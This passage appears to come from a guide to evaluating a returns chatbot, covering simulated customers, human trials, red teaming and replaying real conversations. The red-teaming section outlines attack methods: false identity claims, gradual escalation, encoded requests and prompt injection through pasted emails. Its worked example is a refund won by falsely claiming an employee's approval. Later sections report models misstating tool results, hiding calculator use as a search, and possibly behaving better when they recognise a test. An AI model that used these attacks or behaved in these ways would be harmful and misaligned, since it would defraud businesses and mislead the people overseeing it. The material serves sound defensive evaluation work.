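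Conversations like these can be very cheap. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that 100 valid ones cost $0.11 with UserLM-2.0, a small model trained to play users, and $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. But the conversations are useful only if the simulated customers cause the same difficulties as real ones. The simulated patients in the Oxford experiment did far better than the human participants, and the evidence from shops is also discouraging.

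### Simulated customers compared with people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this on the retail tasks of τ-bench. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Across all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that changed its simulating model between two versions of its application could easily mistake a 9-point difference for an improvement.

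They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers, with about 40 in most groups. They chose 18 tasks so that the agent had completed three of them in none of five simulated runs, three in one run, and so on up to three that it completed every time. The agent's average success rate was therefore 50% with simulated customers, compared with 45.2% with participants in the US.

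The difference was only 5 points because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap across the six difficulty levels was 15.1 points.

Some of this gap may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. A task that failed five times in a row may have failed partly by chance, and would probably go better in another five runs with the same simulated customer. The choice of tasks can't explain the differences between groups of participants, however, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated results. For speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time and the average gap was 11.7 points. For speakers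 of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, it succeeded 39.4% of the time and the average gap was 20.3 points. The difference in success was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of the dialect, although the latter group had only 22 people. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries, but the gap was 18.9 points for young Indian participants, compared with 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English.

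A team that relied on simulated customers would also overestimate how often the agent is at fault. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with people, and they blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people. The last figure probably overstates how often real customers cause failures, because participants were acting out written instructions about somebody else's order and failed the task if they skipped a line, whereas a real customer already knows what she wants.

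### Why simulated customers are easier to serve

Zhou and colleagues' larger experiment tested a newer agent, GPT-5.2, on all 165 tasks, with 31 models simulating customers. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. People wrote short messages 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. Simulated customers also tended to give more details at once, and they complained less when something went wrong. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found that people planning trips, meals or courses mostly worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start.

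Using a more capable model doesn't reliably make the simulated customer more realistic, and neither does telling it how real customers behave. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini such instructions, some features of its messages became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The test covered only 50 tasks, and other instructions might work better. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference between simulated and real users varied a lot with the type of conversation, so a simulator that is convincing in open-ended chat may not be in a conversation about returning a product.

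Models trained specifically to play users might solve this problem. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites work in which such models made assistants look considerably worse, and takes this as a sign that cooperative simulators had been hiding weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success with four specialised models, but they blame those models' poor grasp of their role. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. An assistant can fail because the simulated customer is realistically difficult or talks nonsense, and only the transcript shows which. UserLM-2.0 is newer, but its developers still found its conversations much less natural than real ones.

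Real customers can also lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. A model read the beginning of each real conversation and wrote the customer's next message. For people who eventually bought, the simulated messages showed about the right level of interest. For people who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient barely reduced the difference between buyers and non-buyers, because it made the buyers less interested as well. In the shop, a real customer might close the window after the assistant's third question. A simulated customer will probably answer the fourth and fifth, so the test will record a success.

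### Where simulation has helped

Some studies report better results. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people worked with nine models on maths problems or documents, then tried to reproduce people's ratings of the models with simulated users. With basic instructions, the correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Giving each simulated user a detailed profile, including the person's knowledge and writing habits, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of using people.

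The digital bank Nubank uses simulation to choose which versions of its customer service agent to try on real customers. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions. The simulator ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. A simpler simulator, made by directly prompting GPT-5.6 Sol, ranked the best version last. The bank later used simulation to test 29 configurations of the agent's successor. When it tried its chosen replacement model on real customers, the share of sessions resolved without a request for human help rose by 8.82 percentage points.

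That result supports using simulation as a filter, but four versions are too few to measure how well it ranks them. Live tests of the chosen candidates also can't show whether the simulator rejected a better one. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator. The simulated customers also wrote more than real ones, as simulated users usually do. Only 22.4% of their conversations contained 50 customer words or fewer, compared with 89.0% of the real ones. Apparently, unrealistic simulated customers can still help to rank versions, at least when the differences between versions are large.

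Both successes relied on data that a team doesn't have before launch. Dou and colleagues extracted their profiles from real conversations with the assistants, and Nubank configured its simulator with 4,000 real conversations. The returns team would have to build its profiles from support emails, and nobody has shown that this works as well.

Checking a simulator is difficult too. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as changing their goals or telling them to approve broken work. Evaluation methods taken from three earlier studies, including *SimulatorArena*, detected only five or six of the ten. Users who approved broken work even received higher combined scores from these methods than users without faults. The researchers' own method detected all ten, but this is weaker evidence than it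 seems because they also designed the faults. When they compared six simulators on 351 real work sessions, no simulator was best on every measure.

Simulated customers are most useful to the returns team for finding faults in long conversations and for comparing two versions of the assistant. The team should use the same simulating model for both versions, repeat important comparisons with a second simulating model, and read the transcripts of failures. It shouldn't present the simulated success rate as a forecast of how the assistant will do with real customers.

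### A small trial with real people

Before launch, the team can have people outside the company use the assistant. Thirty people doing four tasks each would produce 120 conversations. Four tasks took 35 to 40 minutes in the study by Seshadri and colleagues. At the $20 an hour that Dou and colleagues paid, paying all thirty would cost about $400, plus any recruitment fees. The participants should resemble the shop's customers and include those whom simulation represents worst, such as Spanish speakers, speakers of other dialects and older people.

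If a task's instructions read "return the blue jacket from order 4417 because it is too small", participants will type more or less that. The team could instead give them a jacket, a mailbox containing the order confirmation and several irrelevant emails, and a sentence explaining that the jacket doesn't fit. Participants then have to find the order number and decide what to mention. Dou and colleagues found that people given random topics had shallow, generic conversations, so they let participants choose a topic and think about it before starting. It would be better still to recruit a few recent customers who want to return something. They have their own money at stake and may give up in the middle, which people with an assigned task are unlikely to do. Someone from support should be ready to correct any mistakes the application makes with their orders.

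Each participant should get a mix of easy and difficult tasks in random order, and several people should do each task. In the maths part of *SimulatorArena*, 34 pairs of people worked on the same problem with the same model, and in 35.3% of the pairs only one of the two reached the right answer. Nobody from the team should help or explain. Participants should be free to stop at any time, and the team should note where they stopped.

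Afterwards, the team asks each participant what will happen next with the return and compares the answer with the order record. This catches the customer who believes a refund is on its way when the assistant has only created a label. In the survey used by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, participants could say that the task had failed, that it had succeeded partly or fully, or that the shop's policy had prevented it. With that last option, the team can separate a correct refusal from a fault.

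A trial of 30 people has a 96% chance of revealing a problem that affects one customer in ten, but only a 26% chance of revealing one that affects one in a hundred. It can therefore find common misunderstandings, but the team still needs its 200 cases to find rarer ones. The team can also add the participants' messages to the test set, where they will probably be among the most realistic.

The team can also give the same tasks to simulated customers and compare the results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend this kind of check on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to see whether people and simulators rank the agents in the same order. If simulated customers prefer the new version and the participants prefer the old one, the team should follow the participants' preference and read their transcripts to find out why.

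## Red teaming an application

The thirty people in the shop's trial want to return something, and none of them has a reason to lie to the assistant or to keep trying after it refuses. The team also needs to know what happens when someone does lie or persist, and how badly the assistant could hurt a customer who means no harm, and it can find out by red teaming.

When developers spend an afternoon trying to break their own chatbot, the exercise has most of the weaknesses of a spot check. The same few people choose the inputs, nobody writes much down, and everyone ends up trying whatever breaks the chatbot easily. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises, most of them run by AI companies. Crowdworkers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Harms that take longer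 to provoke may have gone untested. In a systematic exercise, the team decides beforehand which harms to look for and who will look for each. It records every attempt, then fixes the problems it finds and retests.

The US military was using the term "red team" in the 1960s for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise on language models, in which crowdworkers had the open-ended task of making the AI behave badly. The researchers released a dataset of 38,961 attacks. At the time, the field had no shared norms for running such an exercise or publishing its results.

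### Choosing the harms

Microsoft's red team, formed in 2018, had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues advise starting from the possible harm and working backwards to the ways it could happen. The harm depends on what the application can do and where people use it. A model that summarises patient records can do far more damage than the same model helping someone write fiction.

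Each of the returns assistant's tools could cause harm. The assistant could refund money the shop doesn't owe, or tell a stranger where a customer lives. Other harms arise because some customers will be ill or grieving.

Bullwinkel and colleagues imitate ordinary users as well as attackers. They think the same harmful content is probably worse when an application produces it for an ordinary user than for an attacker. In one operation, they posed as people who had lost a loved one or who spoke of harming themselves, and held long conversations with a chatbot. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A team that thinks only about hackers would probably skip both tests, because they don't involve any trickery.

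For each harm, the team then decides whom to imitate and what that person would have access to. Someone who wants free clothes has the chat window and a valid order. A former partner may know a customer's name and email address but not her password. An outsider can attack without opening the chat by sending a customer an email that she later pastes into it. Testers who can also read the assistant's instructions will find faults faster, but their report has to mention this advantage because a real attacker may not have it.

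The shop's plan might look like this:

| Harm | Person to imitate | Access | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a final-sale item | Customer who wants free clothes | Chat, own orders | Fraud specialist |
| Stranger learns a customer's address | Former partner | Chat, customer's name and email address | Support worker who checks identities |
| Assistant obeys instructions in a pasted email | Outsider who wrote the email | No chat, only the email's text | Security tester |
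| Customer with an allergic reaction gets only a return label | Worried customer | Chat, own order | Pharmacist |
| Spanish speaker can't return a faulty jacket | Ordinary customer | Chat, own order | Spanish-speaking consumer adviser |

Each tester makes 30 attempts, 150 in all, on a copy of the shop with invented customers and no real money. Before testing starts, the team writes down what counts as a successful attempt for each harm, such as a refund for a final-sale item appearing in the payment records.

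### Classes of attack

In the simplest attacks, the user lies about who they are, or invents a fact or a permission that the assistant can't check. Other attacks start harmlessly and escalate in small steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues found these gradual attacks highly effective against many models.

An attacker can also disguise a request by encoding it, translating it or putting it in a picture. One model that Microsoft tested usually refused illegal requests in typed text but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. More capable models can be more vulnerable to encoded requests because they can decode them. Testing a small model with encodings it can't decode would waste time.

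In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document that the application will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model may mistake them for legitimate ones. Some attacks exploit ordinary software flaws without manipulating the model. For example, Microsoft's testers found that a video application used an outdated component that could let a malicious file reach the company's internal systems.

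Academic researchers have developed attacks that use a model's internal calculations to search for a damaging input. Most commercial products don't expose those calculations, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well or better. Their more elaborate operations chained simple steps across several parts of a product, so the returns team should attack the whole assistant, including its tools and help pages, and not just the rented model.

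### Testers and their instructions

Only an expert can judge some answers. Microsoft brought in specialists for several operations because language models are unreliable judges of content about medicine or cybersecurity. The shop's developers may not recognise bad advice about a swollen lip, so the plan includes a pharmacist.

Testers should also be people other than the developers. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, draws a parallel with cryptography, where experts long judged systems by their mathematics. A 1993 survey of cash machine fraud found that nearly all of it came from faulty implementation and human procedures, which those experts had not been examining.

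Gaikwad also put 75 harmful requests to a small open model in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but gave 35 in 375 attempts across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Software translated the requests and a model labelled the answers, so some of the 35 may be errors. Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models did better, and their refusals carried over surprisingly well from English to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The shop's Spanish speakers may therefore be at less risk than Yoruba speakers would be, but neither test involved a returns policy.

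The written instructions also influence what testers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions. A language model used each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers sent to five models, including the one that wrote them. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions explicitly defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31).

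The examples and definitions came from particular source texts, so other features of those texts may explain part of the difference. Human testers may also respond differently from a model. Still, a team that finds few failures of one kind should check what it asked its testers to do before crediting the application for the result. The shop could define success precisely, let testers choose their methods, and keep a copy of the instructions with the results.

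### From an attempt to a repair

Testers should record every attempt, successful or not, along with the full trace, the application version and the person they were imitating. Without the unsuccessful attempts, a reader can't tell whether "no problems found" followed 100 attempts or none.

When an attempt succeeds, the team rates its severity and its repeatability separately. Severity is the damage the failure would do to a customer or the shop in real use. To measure repeatability, the team reruns the same conversation several times. A fault that appears once in 20 runs may be tolerable if it makes a reply clumsy, but it remains serious if it releases money, because a fraudster can try again. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that people may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, so the team needs a written policy for borderline cases.

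A finding for the returns assistant could read as follows (all details are invented):

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Failure | Refund of £60 for a final-sale bag |
| Person imitated | Customer who wants free clothes, with one valid order |
| Sequence | Two refusals, then a false claim that an employee had approved an exception |
| Severity | High: immediate loss, and easy for others to copy |
| Repeatability | 5 of 20 reruns |
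| Cause | Only the written instructions forbid the refund; the refund tool accepts any item |
| Repair | The tool rejects final-sale items unless an employee has recorded an exception |
| Retest | 0 of 20 with the original wording, 0 of 40 with eight rewordings; 20 of 20 valid refunds still work |
| Regression set | Original conversation, two rewordings and one valid refund |

If the repair had done nothing and the true rate was still 25%, the chance of 20 clean reruns would be only 0.3%. The rule is now in the tool's code, which is even more reassuring because a customer can't get the refund by persuading the model. If the developer had only added an instruction to ignore claims about employees, the next tester could have tried a different story. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model may produce any output once it receives untrusted text.

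The team retests valid refunds because a repair can create a new fault. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of attack and repair while preparing them. No team can rule out every attack, so these rounds aim to make an attack take more effort than it's worth. With only a £60 bag at stake, a few rounds may be enough.

### Human and automated red teaming

In automated red teaming, one model writes an attack, reads the application's reply and improves the attack, while another model or a rule written in code checks whether the attack worked. According to Gaikwad, several recent studies found that automated attackers discover more weaknesses on standard benchmarks than people do, at lower cost.

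*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. The researchers took test environments in which people had hidden malicious instructions, removed those instructions and had the model write its own. The model had the highest average success rate of all the methods they compared and did substantially better than the people. The researchers caution that this doesn't make it better than human testers in every setting.

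It is difficult to compare human and automated attackers fairly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains that open competitions attract both experts and beginners, so the average human attempt is a low standard. An automated attacker may also make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person, so it could find more faults per hour even with a lower success rate per attempt.

| | People | Automated attackers |
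|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Few attempts, but across the whole application | Thousands of variations on the harms they are given |
| Cost | Skilled time for every round | Little per attempt, plus setup and checking |
| Novelty | Can notice a harm missing from the list | Mostly new ways to produce a listed harm |
| False alarms | Fewer if experts judge, though experts disagree | Potentially many when real successes are rare |

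The main dispute is whether automation can find new kinds of harm. Gaikwad argues that it searches a fixed list of harms thoroughly but can't discover that the list is incomplete. He says he would be wrong if an attacker confined to an English-centred list found local harms as often as local people do. His argument is convincing for attackers that work from a fixed list, but it doesn't cover a model asked to extend the list, which might well suggest a few harms the team had missed.

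False alarms can use up much of the time that automation saves. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) relies on automatic judges and concedes that human evaluation would have been preferable but would have required specialists for some harms. Suppose the shop runs 10,000 automated attacks and 20 succeed. A judge that recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 1% of the failed attacks will report about 118, of which about 100 are false. For refunds, the team can avoid most of these false alarms by checking the payment records, but it has no such record for bad medical advice.

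*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes more useful measures than the number of successful prompts. They include the number of distinct, confirmed weaknesses found per unit of time, the share that recur in new trials, how much they differ from known attacks, and the false-alarm rate in a sample checked by an expert. By these measures, 500 rewordings of one false story would count as one weakness.

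*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) makes the usual recommendation to combine the two methods. Microsoft's testers use PyRIT, the company's free tool, to vary prompts, run attacks and score replies, but people still set the priorities and define new kinds of harm. The shop could have its five testers search first, then automate hundreds of rewordings of each confirmed finding and rerun them after every change.

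### Public exercises on applications

The US standards agency NIST has run a public exercise on applications as part of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). They covered three scenarios: a television guide that must not reveal spoilers, a meal planner and a travel adviser.

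*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the red teaming, which took place online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 did. They tried to make the meal planner give harmful food advice, the travel adviser invent facts or suggest nonsensical itineraries, and the television guide give away plots. Spoilers would not count as a failure in a general chatbot, so a standard list of harms would probably have missed them.

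The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for an event at a security conference that October. The testers worked in two teams, attacking office software from four companies and looking for six categories of risk from a NIST list. They also judged whether the list was a useful guide. A third exercise, run with Singapore's media regulator in late 2024, tested for cultural bias across nine countries and languages.

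Kennedy and colleagues give no figures for the failures found in any of the three. Their account shows that a public body can recruit hundreds of testers for this work, but not that those testers find more failures than a company's own staff would. Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues at NIST have since published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* (2026), which describes the parts of this kind of evaluation.

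Red teaming was one of the pilot's three levels of testing. According to NIST's *ARIA Orientation Slides Red Teamers*, model testing checks whether an application has the abilities and safeguards its makers claim, red teaming checks only whether someone can make it fail, and field testing examines what people encounter in regular use.

### Why attack success is not a failure rate

If 12 of the shop's 150 attempts succeed, the attack success rate is 8%. The assistant doesn't necessarily fail 8% of customers, because the testers chose difficult situations on purpose, and a tester who finds a weakness will probably spend the remaining attempts exploring it.

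The 8% doesn't predict how often fraudsters will succeed either, because they share what works. If 100 of the month's 50,000 conversations come from people trying to cheat, an 8% success rate would mean eight bad refunds. But if all 100 use the false story from the sample finding before the team fixes the flaw, they will get about 25.

Even comparing two attack success rates is often a mistake. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported 89% success for a new attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack was tried 392 times per harmful request and counted as successful if one chosen answer was harmful, while the older one was tried once. Over 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% probability of working at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave the model Llama 2 7B 160 supposedly harmful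 requests without any special attack. An earlier study had reported 31% success with one answer per request, but they found 83% with 50 answers per request at a very high temperature.

Many of those 160 requests weren't harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests in the political category clearly called for an answer that would break OpenAI's policy.

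The judge can distort a comparison too. If a share $a$ of attacks truly succeed, and the judge recognises a share $t$ of the successes but wrongly flags a share $f$ of the failures, the expected measured rate is

$$t\,a + f\,(1-a)$$

Suppose two applications each give in to half of the attacks. On the first, the judge flags 90% of successful attacks ($t = 0.90$) and wrongly flags 30% of failed ones ($f = 0.30$), so the measured rate is 60%. On the second, $t = 0.76$ and $f = 0.16$, so the measured rate is 46%. The second application looks safer, although the judge is right 80% of the time on both.

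To compare two versions of the assistant, the shop should use the same attacks, number of tries and definition of success, and have a person check a sample of the judge's decisions on each version. This would show which version resists those attacks better. It would reveal little about how the versions perform with ordinary customers, because results on difficult prompts have been poor predictors of changes in real failure rates.

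### Whether red teaming can assure anyone

Feffer and colleagues argued in a 2024 review that people were using the term "red teaming" too loosely for it to provide any assurance. They examined six red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what to test, who should test it or what to report. All six exercises uncovered problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only three led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether anyone had fixed it. The review concluded that offering red teaming as the answer to every risk verges on "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them.

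They based this on public documents and acknowledged that companies may do better work in private. They also found that all six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They therefore object to treating red teaming as proof of safety, but want it used as one method among several.

Partly in reply to earlier criticism, Microsoft's Bullwinkel and colleagues offer a common way of describing each finding, which covers the system, the person the tester imitated, the methods, the weakness and the harm. This would make reports easier to compare. But they are describing their own work, and they don't report how many of the weaknesses they found were later fixed. Kennedy and colleagues respond to a different criticism, that a company's staff share its blind spots, by opening red teaming to the public.

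Chouldechova and colleagues have the most persuasive answer to this criticism, which is that much red teaming was never meant to measure anything. A single bad refund proves that bad refunds are possible, however loosely the exercise was organised. But this defence applies only to faults the testers found. Loose organisation matters a great deal when they find nothing, and the 2026 experiment on instructions has strengthened this part of the criticism.

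Feffer and colleagues recommended in 2024 that every report state at least the resources used, the results against goals set beforehand, the repairs, and any other evaluations of the same system. They also drew up a longer list of questions for planning an exercise. Someone reviewing a red-team report on an application could ask:

- Did the testers attack the model alone or the whole application, and which version?
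- Who chose the harms, and which ones did the team knowingly leave out?
- How many testers came from outside the company, and what did they know about the subject and its users?
- What instructions, access and time did they have, and would a real attacker have more?
- How many attempts did each harm receive, including unsuccessful ones?
- Who or what decided that an attempt had succeeded, and how often was that judge wrong?
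- How severe was each failure, and in how many reruns did it return?
- What did the company change, and did anyone repeat the attack with new wording afterwards?
- Which result would have delayed the launch, and did the company decide this before testing began?

A reviewer should question a red-team report most closely when it has no findings. The reviewer can pick one harm from the list and ask for the traces of the failed attempts to cause it. If the team can't produce them, the reviewer should treat that harm as untested.

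## Replaying real conversations through a new version

Suppose the returns team's assistant has been in use for a month, and the team wants to move it to a newer model. The team can learn little from the regression set and the red-team attacks about how the new version will respond to ordinary customers, so it also uses replay, which means giving the new version messages that customers sent last month.

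OpenAI calls its form of replay Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the models' behavior after release. Few testing methods have been checked this directly, although OpenAI ran the check itself, on its own data.

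### How replay works

For the returns assistant, the steps would be:

1. Draw customer messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including the drawn message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new version write the next answer, under conditions as close as possible to live use.
3. Search these answers for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a grader for each failure type, old or new, and then leave the graders unchanged.
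5. Take the share of answers that each grader flags as the forecast for that failure.
6. After release, run the same graders on live answers and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a customer asked to return a scarf her aunt gave her, the old version asked for the order number, and she wrote "dont have one, she ordered it not me". If the team draws that last message in a random sample, it deletes the old version's reply and has the new version write its own. The message came from a real customer, so the team didn't have to imagine it. A random sample also contains each input group in roughly the proportion in which customers send it, so the team no longer needs the traffic shares it had to guess before launch.

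The forecast is a share of answers, whereas the earlier figures for the shop were shares of conversations. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of containing a fault, about 6% of six-answer conversations will contain it.

### OpenAI's experiment

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

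Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content that OpenAI prohibits, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. A GPT-5 model graded the final answer in each replayed or live conversation.

The four releases allowed three rounds of forecasts, because each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved their system and registered final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the live results. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured replay.

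### Predicting which failures will become more common

A team deciding whether to release a new version first wants to know which failures will become more or less common. OpenAI usually relies on a set it calls Challenging Prompts, real messages that made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine of the categories of prohibited content, which gives 27 cases over three releases. In 13 of them, the failure rate in live use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying real conversations through the new version predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 cases, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts.

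The two methods gave different results in only five of those 13 cases, and replay was right in all five. If neither method were better, replay would be right in all five about 3% of the time. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any of the difficult prompts, so those prompts predicted no change. With the smaller changes included, replay was right in 20 of the 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

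Results on difficult prompts can be misleading because a model may get worse at them while getting better at ordinary messages. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 answers in live use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests of a later model, warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent average traffic.

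### Predicting how often failures will occur

Replay was less accurate at predicting the actual rates. The table shows some GPT-5.4 results per 100,000 answers, taken from the category figures that Williams and colleagues published.

| Behaviour | Live rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
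| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting facts as true while reasoning that they aren't | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. False statements about tools more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. A company that saw such a forecast could have held back the release and looked for the cause.

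The forecast in the last row, for calculator hacking, was the worst. In this behaviour, the model uses its web browser to do a sum but presents this as a search. The forecast implied that the behaviour would fall to a sixth of GPT-5.2's live rate, but it rose to three times that rate. The forecast was 21 times too low, and the researchers acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

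OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's public summary, reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's would have done about as well, with a median error of about 1.5-fold, going by the published category figures.

Williams and colleagues had predicted in their registration that replay would beat this assumption, but it didn't. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the nine that changed less.

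The researchers emphasise the categories with large changes, which matter most to a team, but nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. A forecaster who often predicts change will score well on the categories that changed and poorly on the others. *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, an article on the news site The Decoder, reported the 12 out of 13 result as 92% but did not mention the failure to beat the simple assumption or the 21-fold error.

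In six of nine categories, replay was more accurate than estimates based on the difficult prompts. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). It also depends on a correction the researchers made after seeing the live rates, so they advise against treating it as confirmation.

### Failures that nobody had listed

Forecasts need a list of known failures, but a new model may fail in a new way, so OpenAI also has a language model search the replayed answers for unfamiliar misbehaviour. The researchers know of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in these four releases, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. A retrospective search of replayed GPT-5.1 answers showed that this method would have found the behaviour before release.

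This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and of a fairly frequent behaviour. A search for new failures in GPT-5.4's live conversations found none. The researchers calculated that, with about 700,000 conversations, the search should have found any failure occurring more than about three times per 100,000 answers. The calculation assumes that the search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample, and one success can't establish that.

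### Why forecasts miss

A replay forecast can be wrong because the test conditions differ from live use, or because customers send the new version different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these errors with an extra run. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the failure rate when version $X$ answers messages from version $Y$'s conversations, and $r(X)$ the rate in $X$'s own live use. The ratio of the forecast to the true rate is then

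$$\frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X)} = \frac{r(X \to Y)}{r(X \to X)} \times \frac{r(X \to X)}{r(X)}$$

The first factor on the right compares old and new messages under the same test conditions. The second compares test conditions with live use on the new version's own messages.

Suppose the shop forecasts that 1% of answers will announce a refund too early, but the live rate is 3%. It then replays the new version's live conversations through that same version in the test and gets 1.2%. The change in messages accounts for a factor of 1/1.2, or 0.83, and the test conditions for a factor of 1.2/3, or 0.4. Most of the error therefore comes from the test conditions. Perhaps the refund tool is slow in live use but responds instantly in the test.

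OpenAI's largest errors had the same main source. Under perfectly realistic conditions, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect this happened because they generated the replayed answers with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. Engineers can fix that kind of error more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. However, these results come from successive models in one series, and a product that changes more between versions may attract very different messages.

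Failure rates also varied a good deal while a single model was in use, and for a typical category they varied more within one release than from one release to the next, though OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions. The researchers sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have been better. For the shop, a sample from early December would be a poor guide to January, when people return their presents.

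### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with real users. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that this awareness has already affected the results of some tests of models' behaviour.

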